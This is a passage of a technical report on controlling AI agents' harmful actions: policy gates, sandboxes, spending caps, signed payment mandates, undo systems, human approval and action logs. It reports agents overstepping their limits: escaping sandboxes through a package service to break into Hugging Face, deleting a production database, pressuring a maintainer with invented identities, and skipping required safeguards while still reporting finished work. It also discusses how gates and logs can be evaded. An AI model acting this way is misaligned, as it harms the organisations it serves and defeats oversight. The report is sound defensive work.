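A judge that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for honest mistakes. It is weaker against an attacker, who, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, can look for the remaining 1%. A judge also takes more computation. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a gate built from a written policy with a language model that judged each change. Over 250 simulated tasks, the model needed 347 calls, while the gate needed none and took about three microseconds per decision. The agents' task success did not differ significantly between the two. But when a locally hosted model judged the changes, the agents completed 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared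 with 32% under the gate.

### Enforcement in the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking actions at the agent's connections. Each agent gets a companion program, called a sidecar, that intercepts its requests to tools, services and other agents. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive parts, deny it or refer it to a person. Fixed rules handle clear cases, and a component that considers the user's intent and the agent's recent activity handles the rest.

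An organisation could put sidecars around agents from several suppliers without changing the agents. Access is off by default, so an agent working in staging would have no permission to delete production volumes, whatever tokens it found. Tran and colleagues have not evaluated the design. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context the agent supplies, and that the sidecar cannot control what an outside service does with a request.

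The designs differ in which causes of harm they address:

| Design | Causes it mainly addresses | Second payment of INV-2291 |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Injected text, and mistakes that go beyond the task | Allows it |
| AgentSpec | Any cause, if a rule describes the harmful action | Stops it if a rule checks the ledger |
| CaMeL | Injected text, including text passed on by another agent | Allows it |
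| AgentTrust | Mistakes and attacks that lead to recognisably dangerous commands | Probably allows it |
| Network sidecar | Any cause, if the policy forbids the request | Might stop it, but untested |

Progent and CaMeL both trust the user's request, so an employee who misuses an agent is a particular problem for them. Progent also supports organisation-wide rules, which can still forbid some operations no matter who requests them.

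### What a gate stopped in tests

Jing's experiment measures how much each layer contributes. Its 313 cases cover normal work, openly dangerous operations, attempts to get past the gate, tampering with approvals, and broken components. Jing assumes that the agent is the adversary, so the results don't depend on why it proposes a harmful action. The attack figures below come from the 117 attempts to get past the gate that could have worked, and the false denial figures come from 54 normal tasks.

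| Configuration | Successful attacks | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design with separate executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating system restriction on what a program may change. It accounts for the entire last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. Unlike the gate, it doesn't have to interpret a command in advance, because it blocks forbidden writes when the command attempts them. But it can't evaluate invoices or refunds.

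The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The gate allowed work in two areas of the disk, but the sandbox allowed changes in only one, so the sandbox blocked six legitimate tasks that the gate had approved. Matching the two settings might prevent most of these denials. Because the test included only 54 normal tasks, the true false-denial rate for this configuration could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

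The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is somewhat lucky, because none of those five had succeeded in the simulation. The tests also used a single Windows computer and mostly involved files and commands, so they don't measure how well a gate would prevent wrong payments.

For comparison, Jing gave three language models written instructions to require approval before any dangerous action, with no gate to enforce them. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This overstates how often they went ahead without asking, because Jing's headline figures, including those for the gate, count a request for confirmation as permission, since an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, all five runs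 of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found a similar difference between instructing a model and enforcing a rule. The models' prompt included a rule that high-risk calls needed a signed token. When given a forged record, three OpenAI models attempted the forbidden call at least 99% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the model rejects every call without a valid token.

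### When a protection fails

When protective software fails, it can either let actions through (fail open), as Copilot Studio's check does by default, or block them (fail closed).

Ma and colleagues studied what agents do when a protective step fails. Their tasks required a backup before changing a file, a scan before uploading one, or an access check before querying a database. They ran 756 trials across seven models and made the protective service fail in some of the trials. In 41 of 249 completed runs with targeted failures, the agent continued without the protection. Random failures led to the same behaviour in 9 of 247 runs.

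In 39 of those 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a manager who looked only at the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. Telling the agent about the problem did not reliably help. In another experiment, agents continued with unprotected operations in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

A third of the runs with no induced failure also lacked a required protection. When a safeguard is only a step in the agent's instructions, the action can go ahead without it whenever the agent skips that step. Many of the models were old, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the newest models.

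Ma and colleagues then built a gate that fails closed. Before a file edit, it checks that an identical copy of the original exists, whichever tool made the copy. If the backup service is down, the agent may find another way to make the copy, but it can't edit the file until the copy exists. In a separate experiment, 576 of 864 runs used the gate. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without it, as should happen if the gate is correctly placed.

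Blocking left some legitimate work unfinished. When the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only refused unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if the gate also explained how to meet the requirement. With the explanations, DeepSeek Flash's safe completions rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. For a payment agent, a useful refusal might say that the ledger is unavailable and that the agent should leave the invoice open and try later.

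Failing closed is usually right for payments and deletions, because a delay does less harm than a loss. It can be wrong for an action that limits damage. If an agent needs to close a firewall port during an attack, a gate that has lost its connection to the policy server shouldn't block the action and leave the port open. An organisation has to decide for each operation whether the gate should fail open or closed, and then test that it does. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the gate's environment, the gate failed closed in only 87.5% of cases.

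### Would better models make gates unnecessary?

If models keep getting better at staying within their task, a gate might seem like a burdensome temporary measure. Some evidence supports this view, since GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised scope in OpenAI's own test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and can get in the way of useful work.

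The paper gives two reasons for keeping the outside controls. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what it may do can misjudge what the user authorised. Second, a model's behaviour varies between runs and with small changes in its input, while a gate checks every action against the same explicit policy.

Jing's results support the second reason. GPT-6 Astra, one of the three models that received only written instructions, refused none of the 59 attempts to get a dangerous command approved, although it sometimes asked for confirmation. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI measured whether the model oversteps while pursuing a task, not whether it stops a dangerous command that someone asks it to run. A company would need the model to behave well in both situations, and good results on one test don't guarantee good results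 on the other.

The opposite objection is that capable models will find a way around any gate. The Hugging Face intrusion is the obvious example. During OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

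*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete enforcement. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf, and nothing checked those requests. That explanation is convincing for this incident, but preventing the next one may be harder because a large company has many shared services, and a capable agent may find an unchecked route before the security team does. The paper concedes that complete containment is difficult to build and validate.

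Both objections are weak against a gate that prevents duplicate payments. An accounts agent that has lost a confirmation isn't trying to escape, and even a better model can't determine whether the money left the account unless something checks the ledger. Better models would help more with the cancellation notice to Okafor, which began with a misread email.

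## Limits, approvals and undo for payments, settings and messages

A policy gate will let some harmful actions through, because nobody wrote a rule for the case or because a record the gate uses was wrong. An organisation can still limit the damage by capping what an agent may do in an hour and by making more of its actions reversible.

### Ranking the actions

Refunding an order and deleting a database need different precautions, so an organisation first has to rank the actions its agents can take. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes by how far someone can undo them, and suggest a policy for each:

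- R0, no effect: the agent may act freely.
- R1, restorable: the agent can put the earlier state back. It may act, then notify someone.
- R2, compensable: a known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost. The agent asks, or draws on a pre-approved budget.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent asks every time.
- R4, irreversible: the agent never acts without a person's authorisation.

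An action counts as R1 only if somebody has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent lists a £400 camera at £4. The old price is on record and the agent can restore it, but if a customer has already bought the camera, restoring the price doesn't undo the sale.

Reversibility alone isn't enough to rank actions by danger. Waghmare and Sufi put any message to an outsider in R4, the same class as destroying a database, because the recipient can't unread it. Applied literally, their policy would stop a customer service agent from answering any email on its own. They also say that the classes don't replace a judgement of severity. The table therefore adds the blast radius, the value at stake and the speed of the harm, and lists the most dangerous action first.

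| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Value at stake | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a live volume that holds its own backups | R4 | Every customer | The company's records | Seconds |
| Open a remote-login port to the internet | R3: closing it doesn't remove an intruder | Every machine behind the firewall | Unknown, possibly very large | Whenever an attacker finds it |
| Pay INV-2291 twice | R3: the supplier has to return the money | One supplier account | £4,180 | Up to a day or so |
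| Tell Okafor by mistake that the policy is cancelled | R4 | One customer | The price of a second policy | When Okafor reads it |
| Refund $80 in error | R3: the customer has to agree to pay again | One order | $80 | Seconds, and easy to repeat |
| Start an unneeded cloud server | R2: delete it and pay for the hours used | One bill | A few dollars an hour | Slow |

Other people might reasonably rank these differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, the resulting class matched the project's own draft for only 75 and was higher for 67. The class also depends on circumstances. For example, a volume is much less dangerous to delete if it has a separate, tested backup. An organisation should write down its reasons for each rank so it can revisit them when the backups change.

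### The loss before someone intervenes

A wrong $80 refund is near the bottom of the table, but an agent can repeat it very quickly. A simple formula gives the cost of a repeated mistake:

*loss before intervention = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to intervention*

Suppose a fault makes a shop's agent issue 30 wrong refunds a minute at $80 each, and someone notices and stops it after 20 minutes. The loss is 30 × $80 × 20 = $48,000.

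Now suppose the gate also enforces a rolling hourly cap, which refuses any refund that would bring the total for the previous 60 minutes above $2,000. The agent reaches the cap after 25 refunds, in about 50 seconds. The gate refuses the rest, so the loss is still $2,000 when someone stops the agent after 20 minutes.

Losses can exceed the $2,000 hourly cap, depending on how it is set up. If it resets at the start of each clock hour, an agent that goes wrong at 9:59 can lose $2,000 before ten o'clock and another $2,000 just after. If each of five agents has its own cap, the shop could lose $10,000 in an hour. Even a rolling cap lets more refunds through as old ones drop out of the window, so a fault that goes unnoticed for twelve hours overnight could cost $24,000. The gate should therefore pause the agent when it reaches the cap, until a person has checked it.

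Caps also stop legitimate work. After a product recall, genuine refunds might exceed $2,000 an hour, and the gate would hold them until someone raised the limit. A shop can use its own records to set the cap somewhat above the refund total for its busiest ordinary hour.

A rate cap does not prevent a single destructive call. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the production volume with one request, which a limit of one deletion an hour would have allowed. In the formula, the number of actions is one and the loss per action is the whole database. Once the deletion is final, stopping the agent does not reduce the loss. The organisation has to reduce the loss from that one call or delay its effect long enough for someone to cancel it.

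### Payments

Caps work well for payments because every payment has an amount. A company usually needs one limit for each payment and another for the total, since an agent could otherwise make many small payments. Approval thresholds can also be bypassed this way. If payments over £5,000 need a person's approval, an agent could pay a supplier £12,000 in three parts of £4,000 without approval, perhaps because the supplier sent three invoices. Applying the threshold to each supplier's daily total prevents this.

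A list of approved payees limits where money can go, but adding to the list can unintentionally raise the total an agent can spend. According to Dakota's documentation, its payment service gives each payee on an agent's list a separate budget. With ten payees at $1,000 each, the agent can spend $10,000, and adding an eleventh raises that to $11,000 although nobody has approved a larger total. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments.

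None of these limits would reliably stop the second payment of INV-2291, because it goes to an approved supplier for an ordinary amount. To prevent it, the payment service can require an idempotency key, an identifier it will act on only once. If the agent sends the same key again, the service returns the result of the first payment and moves no money. The key has to come from the invoice, for example "INV-2291", because an agent that invents a new key for each attempt will still pay twice. Two genuine instalments would need separate keys, such as "INV-2291/1" and "INV-2291/2". The key doesn't cover payments made outside the service, so the gate should still check the ledger.

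Dual approval, in which two people must agree, is worth the extra work for large payments and for changes to a supplier's bank details. The second approver should confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file, because rereading the invoice adds little if it is forged.

### Signed payment mandates

When an agent buys from another company, that company can't see the buyer's gate or its rules. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. AP2 doesn't move money itself. When the user won't be present for the purchase, it works like this, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

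1. The user reviews a set of limits on a trusted screen and approves an "open" mandate, which names the agent's key.
2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout.
4. The merchant and the provider of the payment credentials check the closed mandate against the user's limits.
5. They return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

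AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run the trusted screen, and the checks must run in deterministic code even if the company uses a model elsewhere. This keeps an injected instruction from changing what the user sees or how the limits apply.

Limits on an agent's payments can cover the amount, the payees, the payment date, the number of payments and the total budget. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent spends $199. A budget works only if someone keeps a running total, because no single mandate shows what the agent has already spent.

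AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its sample limit gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote the limit in cents and another's read it as dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

AP2 has a sensible rule for lost confirmations. An agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. If a payment goes through but the receipt is lost, the agent has no rejection, so it must not try again. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies should check for repeats as well. Each payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout, which makes a second payment for the same checkout recognisable, although a new checkout for the same goods would have a different hash.

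BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival design from a banking standards group, criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke a compromised agent's authority while the agent is running, and for not recording which policy permitted a payment. The criticism uses mandate names from an older version of AP2. The current version recommends giving each open mandate the shortest practical lifetime, which limits how long a compromised agent can use it but doesn't let anyone cancel it early.

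AP2 is at an early stage. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates version 0.2 to April 2026. Google contributed the protocol that month to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for passkeys, where a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further. In late July, Lumar, a website analytics company, found early pilots but no verified production deployment by an outside company. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents that pay by card. AP2 is built around shop checkouts, so a company whose agent pays supplier invoices by bank transfer would probably gain little from it today.

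### Settings and stored data

A change to a setting has no amount to cap, so the limits have to apply to what the agent can access. A credential for the task might permit one operation on one staging server and expire after 15 minutes. If the agent leaves it in a file, it will be useless to anyone who finds it the next day. Narrow credentials take work to issue, and they don't help when the task itself requires the harmful change.

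A dry run computes what a change would do without making it. Suppose an agent is cleaning up unused firewall rules. A list of three rules is probably fine, but a list of 300 suggests the agent has misunderstood "unused". The gate can refuse any plan that removes more than ten rules. The system may change before the real run, so the executor should stop if the list is different by then.

Staging a change means applying it to a small part of the system first. An agent could update one of fifty servers, wait ten minutes while software checks for errors, and then continue. This reduces the loss per action in the formula, because a bad update breaks only one server at first. Staging is less useful for the open login port, since an intruder needs only one exposed machine. A better safeguard in that case is to have the port close automatically after an hour unless somebody extends the time.

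Deletion is the easiest destructive action to make reversible. The system marks a volume as deleted but keeps the data for a set period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. A company with no weekend staff needs a longer period, because 48 hours from Friday evening ends on Sunday evening. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to shorten the period.

Delayed deletion protects the data but doesn't necessarily prevent an outage. If the volume goes offline immediately, the mistake is hard to miss, but customers are affected until somebody restores the volume. Keeping it online until the delay ends avoids disruption in the meantime, but everyone may overlook the pending deletion. The second option is better for a production database, provided that a person receives a warning.

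Backups need separate credentials for much the same reason. An agent may be allowed to create a backup, but no token it can find should be able to delete one. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* also recommends regular recovery tests, and concludes that companies should never let an agent do anything their systems can't quickly undo. That is a good rule for storage volumes, but it is too strict for email because it would stop agents from sending any message that can't be recalled.

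### Systems that undo an agent's work

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction made up of steps, each paired with a compensating step that undoes it. If a travel system can't book the hotel, for example, it cancels the flight it has already booked. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the work, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. POLAR itself looks for a sequence of undo steps before a call runs, and rejects the call if it is not reversible enough.

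A rollback also has to be reflected in the agent's context. If the system restores the files but the context still says that the agent edited them, the agent will continue as if those edits were in place. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together, while keeping a memory of lessons from the failed attempt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. It starts with 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In 68% of those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about bad losses, so the true share of cases with permanent loss may well be lower.

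YoloFS is a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can see which files a command changed and go back if the result is wrong. Nobody has to predict a command's effects from its text.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agents left the changes because they seemed to fit the goal, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the normal success rate of 99% and interrupted the user less often.

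Eleven tasks is a small test, and the last three cases depend on the user reading the changes carefully. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't hold back a payment or a deletion request to a cloud provider, which takes effect on somebody else's computer.

Undoing a change can destroy data. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list at nine and a colleague adds a new product at ten. Restoring the earlier copy at eleven removes both the corruption and the new product. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases where someone else had edited it. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

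### Messages

Once a recipient has read a message, the sender can correct it but not recall it. If Okafor buys a second policy because of the mistaken cancellation notice, the insurer may have to pay for that policy even after sending a correction that explains what happened. Controls on messages therefore have to work mostly before the message is sent.

Recipient limits reduce the number of people a harmful message can reach. The limit should count recipients rather than calls, because an agent can email 10,000 customers with one call. It also has to count the members of a mailing list, which otherwise looks like a single address. A support agent that answers one customer at a time could be limited to one outside recipient per message, with a person approving any larger mailing.

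A delay before sending a message leaves time to stop it. The system might hold each notice for ten minutes while a separate program compares it with what the customer wrote, or while a colleague looks through the queue. Unless a person or program checks the queue, the delay only postpones the harm. Messages that are useless if they arrive late, such as fraud alerts and login codes, should skip the delay.

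Messages that make commitments deserve more attention than others because they change what the company owes or is owed. Examples are confirming a cancellation, promising a refund and accepting a supplier's terms. A keyword rule may miss a promise in the middle of a friendly paragraph, so it is safer to keep commitments out of free text. The agent would call an operation such as `offer_refund(order)`, the gate would check the order, and a template would supply the wording. Another model could scan the remaining free text for promises, though it may miss some.

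Agents also accept commitments. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. In the article's example, a consumer tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget but not, say, a nonrefundable booking. A spending cap would allow that booking, so a company also needs to review terms.

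### What human approval can and can't catch

Most of these controls eventually refer something to a person, who may not notice the problem. The best experiment so far is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

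People who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 excessive ones, or 40%. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, let through 60%. The rules themselves were rarely the cause, because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then approved most of the requests. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

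No real money was at stake in Yan's study, and a trained accounts clerk might do better than the volunteers. The volunteers also saw only 18 actions. A clerk who sees hundreds a day will probably pay less attention to each, which is known as approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues report that users of coding agents often respond to frequent prompts by approving everything blindly or by turning the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust in the agent. Repeated approval may therefore be a poor reason for a product to widen an agent's permissions.

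Approval prompts are hard to reduce without missing attacks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different policies would have asked for approval. Asking before every change would have interrupted about 85% of the harmless runs that succeeded. It would also have caught the harmful action in 18 of the 29 attacks where they could identify one. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the prompts by over 40%, but would have caught the harmful action in only nine of those attacks.

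Asking for approval before every change averaged about 1.6 prompts per harmless run. At a company whose agents complete 40,000 tasks a day, that would be roughly 63,000 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, they would occupy about 65 people full time. This estimate is rough because the recordings come from benchmarks and a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference in August, raises the same problem of scale, with enterprises about to deploy agents by the thousands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are badly designed for oversight and that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. This loss of skill seems plausible in accounts work, where someone who no longer reconciles invoices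 may get worse at spotting duplicates. They want developers to design for the overseer's needs, and don't suggest giving up on oversight.

Sarginson (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, calling for human authorisation that others can verify. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute gives this view some support. Neely (2026) describes it in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*. During a security test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the attempt, but the institute warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

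These positions are compatible if people review few actions, and do so properly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable gate, which first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. With the ranking above, a person would review the volume deletion and the open port, while caps and duplicate checks would handle most refunds and payments.

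The information approvers see matters as much as how often they are asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the conventional approval screen as lacking the action's arguments, the relevant policy and the history. Agents often add their own explanation, which can make things worse. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an accurate summary did not protect a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation beside it. The summary helped only when the explanation was absent.

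For the second payment of INV-2291, a useful screen might show this:

```
Pay          Harrow Print Ltd, 4180.00 GBP
For          INV-2291
Ledger       Payment for this invoice sent 9 minutes ago,
             confirmation not received
Reversible   Only if the supplier returns the money
```

The gate, not the agent, would fill in every line from the proposed call and the ledger. The last line is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. An approver could see within seconds that the payment may be a duplicate.

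A refusal also has to cover other ways an agent could get the same result, a problem that *Let the Agent Do It?* raises. If a person refuses to let an agent delete a volume with one tool, the gate should block that deletion through any other tool, at least until the person changes the decision.

### Agents that approve one another

A second agent could handle approvals when there are tens of thousands a day. Jing notes that Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers cites financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. This can catch slips, but it isn't separation of duties in the traditional sense. Separation of duties works between people because the second person has separate knowledge and can be held responsible for a bad approval, and a second agent may lack both.

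Suppose an accounts agent can't approve its own payments but can message a finance agent that can approve them. The accounts agent writes, "Please approve INV-2291, it is due today." The finance agent treats this as an instruction from a colleague and approves the payment. The log shows two identities, although only one agent made a decision. This can happen without malice, because asking the finance agent is the quickest way for the accounts agent to finish its task. An agent that can start its own subagents could even create the approver.

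Shared errors are a problem even when the second agent really tries to check. A checking agent that catches 95% of wrong payments in a general test may do much worse in practice, because it sees only the wrong payments that a similar agent has already mistaken for correct ones. Jing's experiments exclude collusion between agents, so they don't show how often approvals of this kind fail.

A gate can make approvals more independent by rejecting any that come from an agent that the proposing agent started or can instruct, or from one that answers to the same person. It can also show the approver the ledger entry instead of the proposer's message. An agent that reads the ledger may well catch the second payment of INV-2291, though a duplicate check would catch it with less computation. A person should approve the deletion of a production volume or a change to a supplier's bank details, through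 a channel that no agent can write to.

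## Signals and logs that reveal a harmful action

Some harmful actions will get past every gate, cap and approver, so an organisation also has to monitor what its agents do and what changes as a result. DLP alerts are little help because they depend on whether data matches a pattern, how much of it someone sends and where it goes.

### DLP signals and action signals

The table lists those three signals alongside six that describe the action itself. The examples are the second payment of INV-2291, the deletion of a storage volume before anyone has migrated its data, and the mistaken cancellation notice to Okafor.

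| Signal | Second payment | Premature deletion | Mistaken notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLP: content match | Bank details, as in any payment | None | Policy number, as in any notice |
| DLP: volume sent | A few lines | A few lines | A few lines |
| DLP: destination | The usual accounting system | The usual cloud provider | The right customer |
| Action: operation and target | Routine payment to a known supplier | Destructive, but routine after a migration | Routine notice |
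| Action: authority used | The agent's own token | The agent's own token | The agent's own token |
| Action: distance from the task | Within it | Within it | The customer asked only for a price |
| Action: order of calls | Follows a payment call that ended in an error | Comes before any check of the copy | No cancellation request came first |
| Action: rate | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Action: change in system state | One invoice, two payments | No copy of the data remains | None, so the policy is still active |

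The DLP signals would look the same if the calls were harmless. The order of calls is suspicious in all three cases, and the state of the system afterwards shows what went wrong. Authority and rate look normal in these cases but can reveal other kinds of harm. For example, the agent at PocketOS used a token meant for managing web domains, and an agent that issues 30 wrong refunds a minute would stand out by its rate alone.

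Comparing an agent with its own past is a sensible way to judge its rate of actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends learning a baseline for each deployment that covers which tools the agent uses, how often, with what arguments and at what cost. A sudden rise in deletions would trigger an alert even if each deletion was permissible.

Distance from the task is harder to measure. A simple method is to list the operations and systems that each type of task normally involves and flag any call outside the list. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more precise method, which compares each action, the calls before it, and the source of each argument with known legitimate runs. A payment would stand out if its account number came from an email instead of the usual supplier register, but legitimate work that the agent has rarely done would also stand out.

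Agents also stray from their tasks fairly often without doing damage. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded what coding agents did at the operating-system level. Of the tasks that an agent completed successfully in all three attempts, 18% involved activity unrelated to the task. Alerting on every departure would therefore produce many false alarms, so distance from the task is more useful when combined with another signal, such as a destructive operation.

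### What an action log has to contain

These signals are available only if the log contains the right fields. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log may also show that an agent used a permission without showing whether the permission was still valid at that moment.

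Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each event:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy decision
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed
- the information the agent relied on
- the versions of the code involved
- who delegated the task

The record below covers most of these. It shows the second payment of INV-2291 as a company without a duplicate check might log it.

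```
{
  "event_id": "evt-20418",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:23:07Z",
  "agent": "accounts-agent/3.2",
  "on_behalf_of": "user:accounts-clerk-4",
  "task": "Pay the invoices due this week",
  "credential": {"id": "tok-88",
                 "permits": "create payments",
                 "valid_until": "2026-12-01T18:00:00Z"},
  "operation": "create_payment",
  "arguments": {"payee": "Harrow Print Ltd",
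                "account": "GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32",
                "amount": 4180.00, "currency": "GBP",
                "reference": "INV-2291"},
  "argument_source": "evt-20391 (list_unpaid_invoices)",
  "policy": {"version": "pay-14", "verdict": "allow",
             "approved_by": null},
  "state_before": {"invoiced": 4180.00, "paid": 4180.00},
  "outcome": "success",
  "state_after": {"invoiced": 4180.00, "paid": 8360.00},
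  "previous_record": "sha256:5c1e..."
}
```

The two state fields matter most for this payment. A separate program fills them in from the ledger, so they don't depend on the agent's own assessment. A query for invoices where the amount paid exceeds the amount invoiced would find the duplicate. Without those fields, the record would look like that of any other successful payment.

The outcome field should allow "unknown" as well as "success" and "failure", as the format in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does. When the confirmation of the first payment went missing, recording "failure" would have been an incorrect guess. Companies needn't invent every field name, because OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, already has names for a tool call's identifier and arguments.

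Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues on synthetic logs, every result of a structured query about policy decisions was relevant, compared with 1.3% of plain text search results.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's supplier may forbid customers to store it. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber that collects it because it helps analysts understand why an agent acted. It seems reasonable to use the reasoning as a lead for an investigation, but not as proof of what happened.

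An action log itself contains sensitive data, such as the supplier's bank details in the record above. *SoK* suggests storing hashes of the arguments. A hash can show that two calls had identical arguments, but an investigator can't read the amount from it. A company could hash the account number and keep the amount and invoice number readable. Uber removes secrets from its records where possible, restricts access to security staff and deletes the records after 13 months.

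### Records that go missing

A log can be missing records even if the ones it contains have all the right fields. Jing found that when two programs wrote to the same log file at once, 9.66% of records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Some other lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without reporting it.

Making the writers take turns and forcing each record onto the disk before continuing eliminated the loss in every test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay is almost certainly worth accepting for a payment or a deletion. These figures come from one file on one Windows computer, so a company that uses a proper database for its log may never have the problem. It should still test with as many simultaneous writers as it has agents, and count damaged lines separately.

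Someone might also alter the log deliberately. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before, as in the last field of the sample. Changing an old record then breaks the chain. But a chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design does not guarantee completeness.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, and every signature is valid. The company's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

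The remedy is a second record that the agent can't write to, such as a bank statement, a mail gateway's log or a cloud provider's log. Zhao recommends comparing the two. An entry found only in the agent's log suggests that the action failed or never took place, and one found only in the second record suggests that the agent acted without logging it. In Zhao's case, the fourth email could also have come from a person using the same account, which is a good reason to give every agent its own account.

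According to TechInformed, joint guidance from several governments' cyber security agencies recommends using more than one independent monitoring system to check agents' reports against system logs. It also recommends holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

### A rule that acts before the last call

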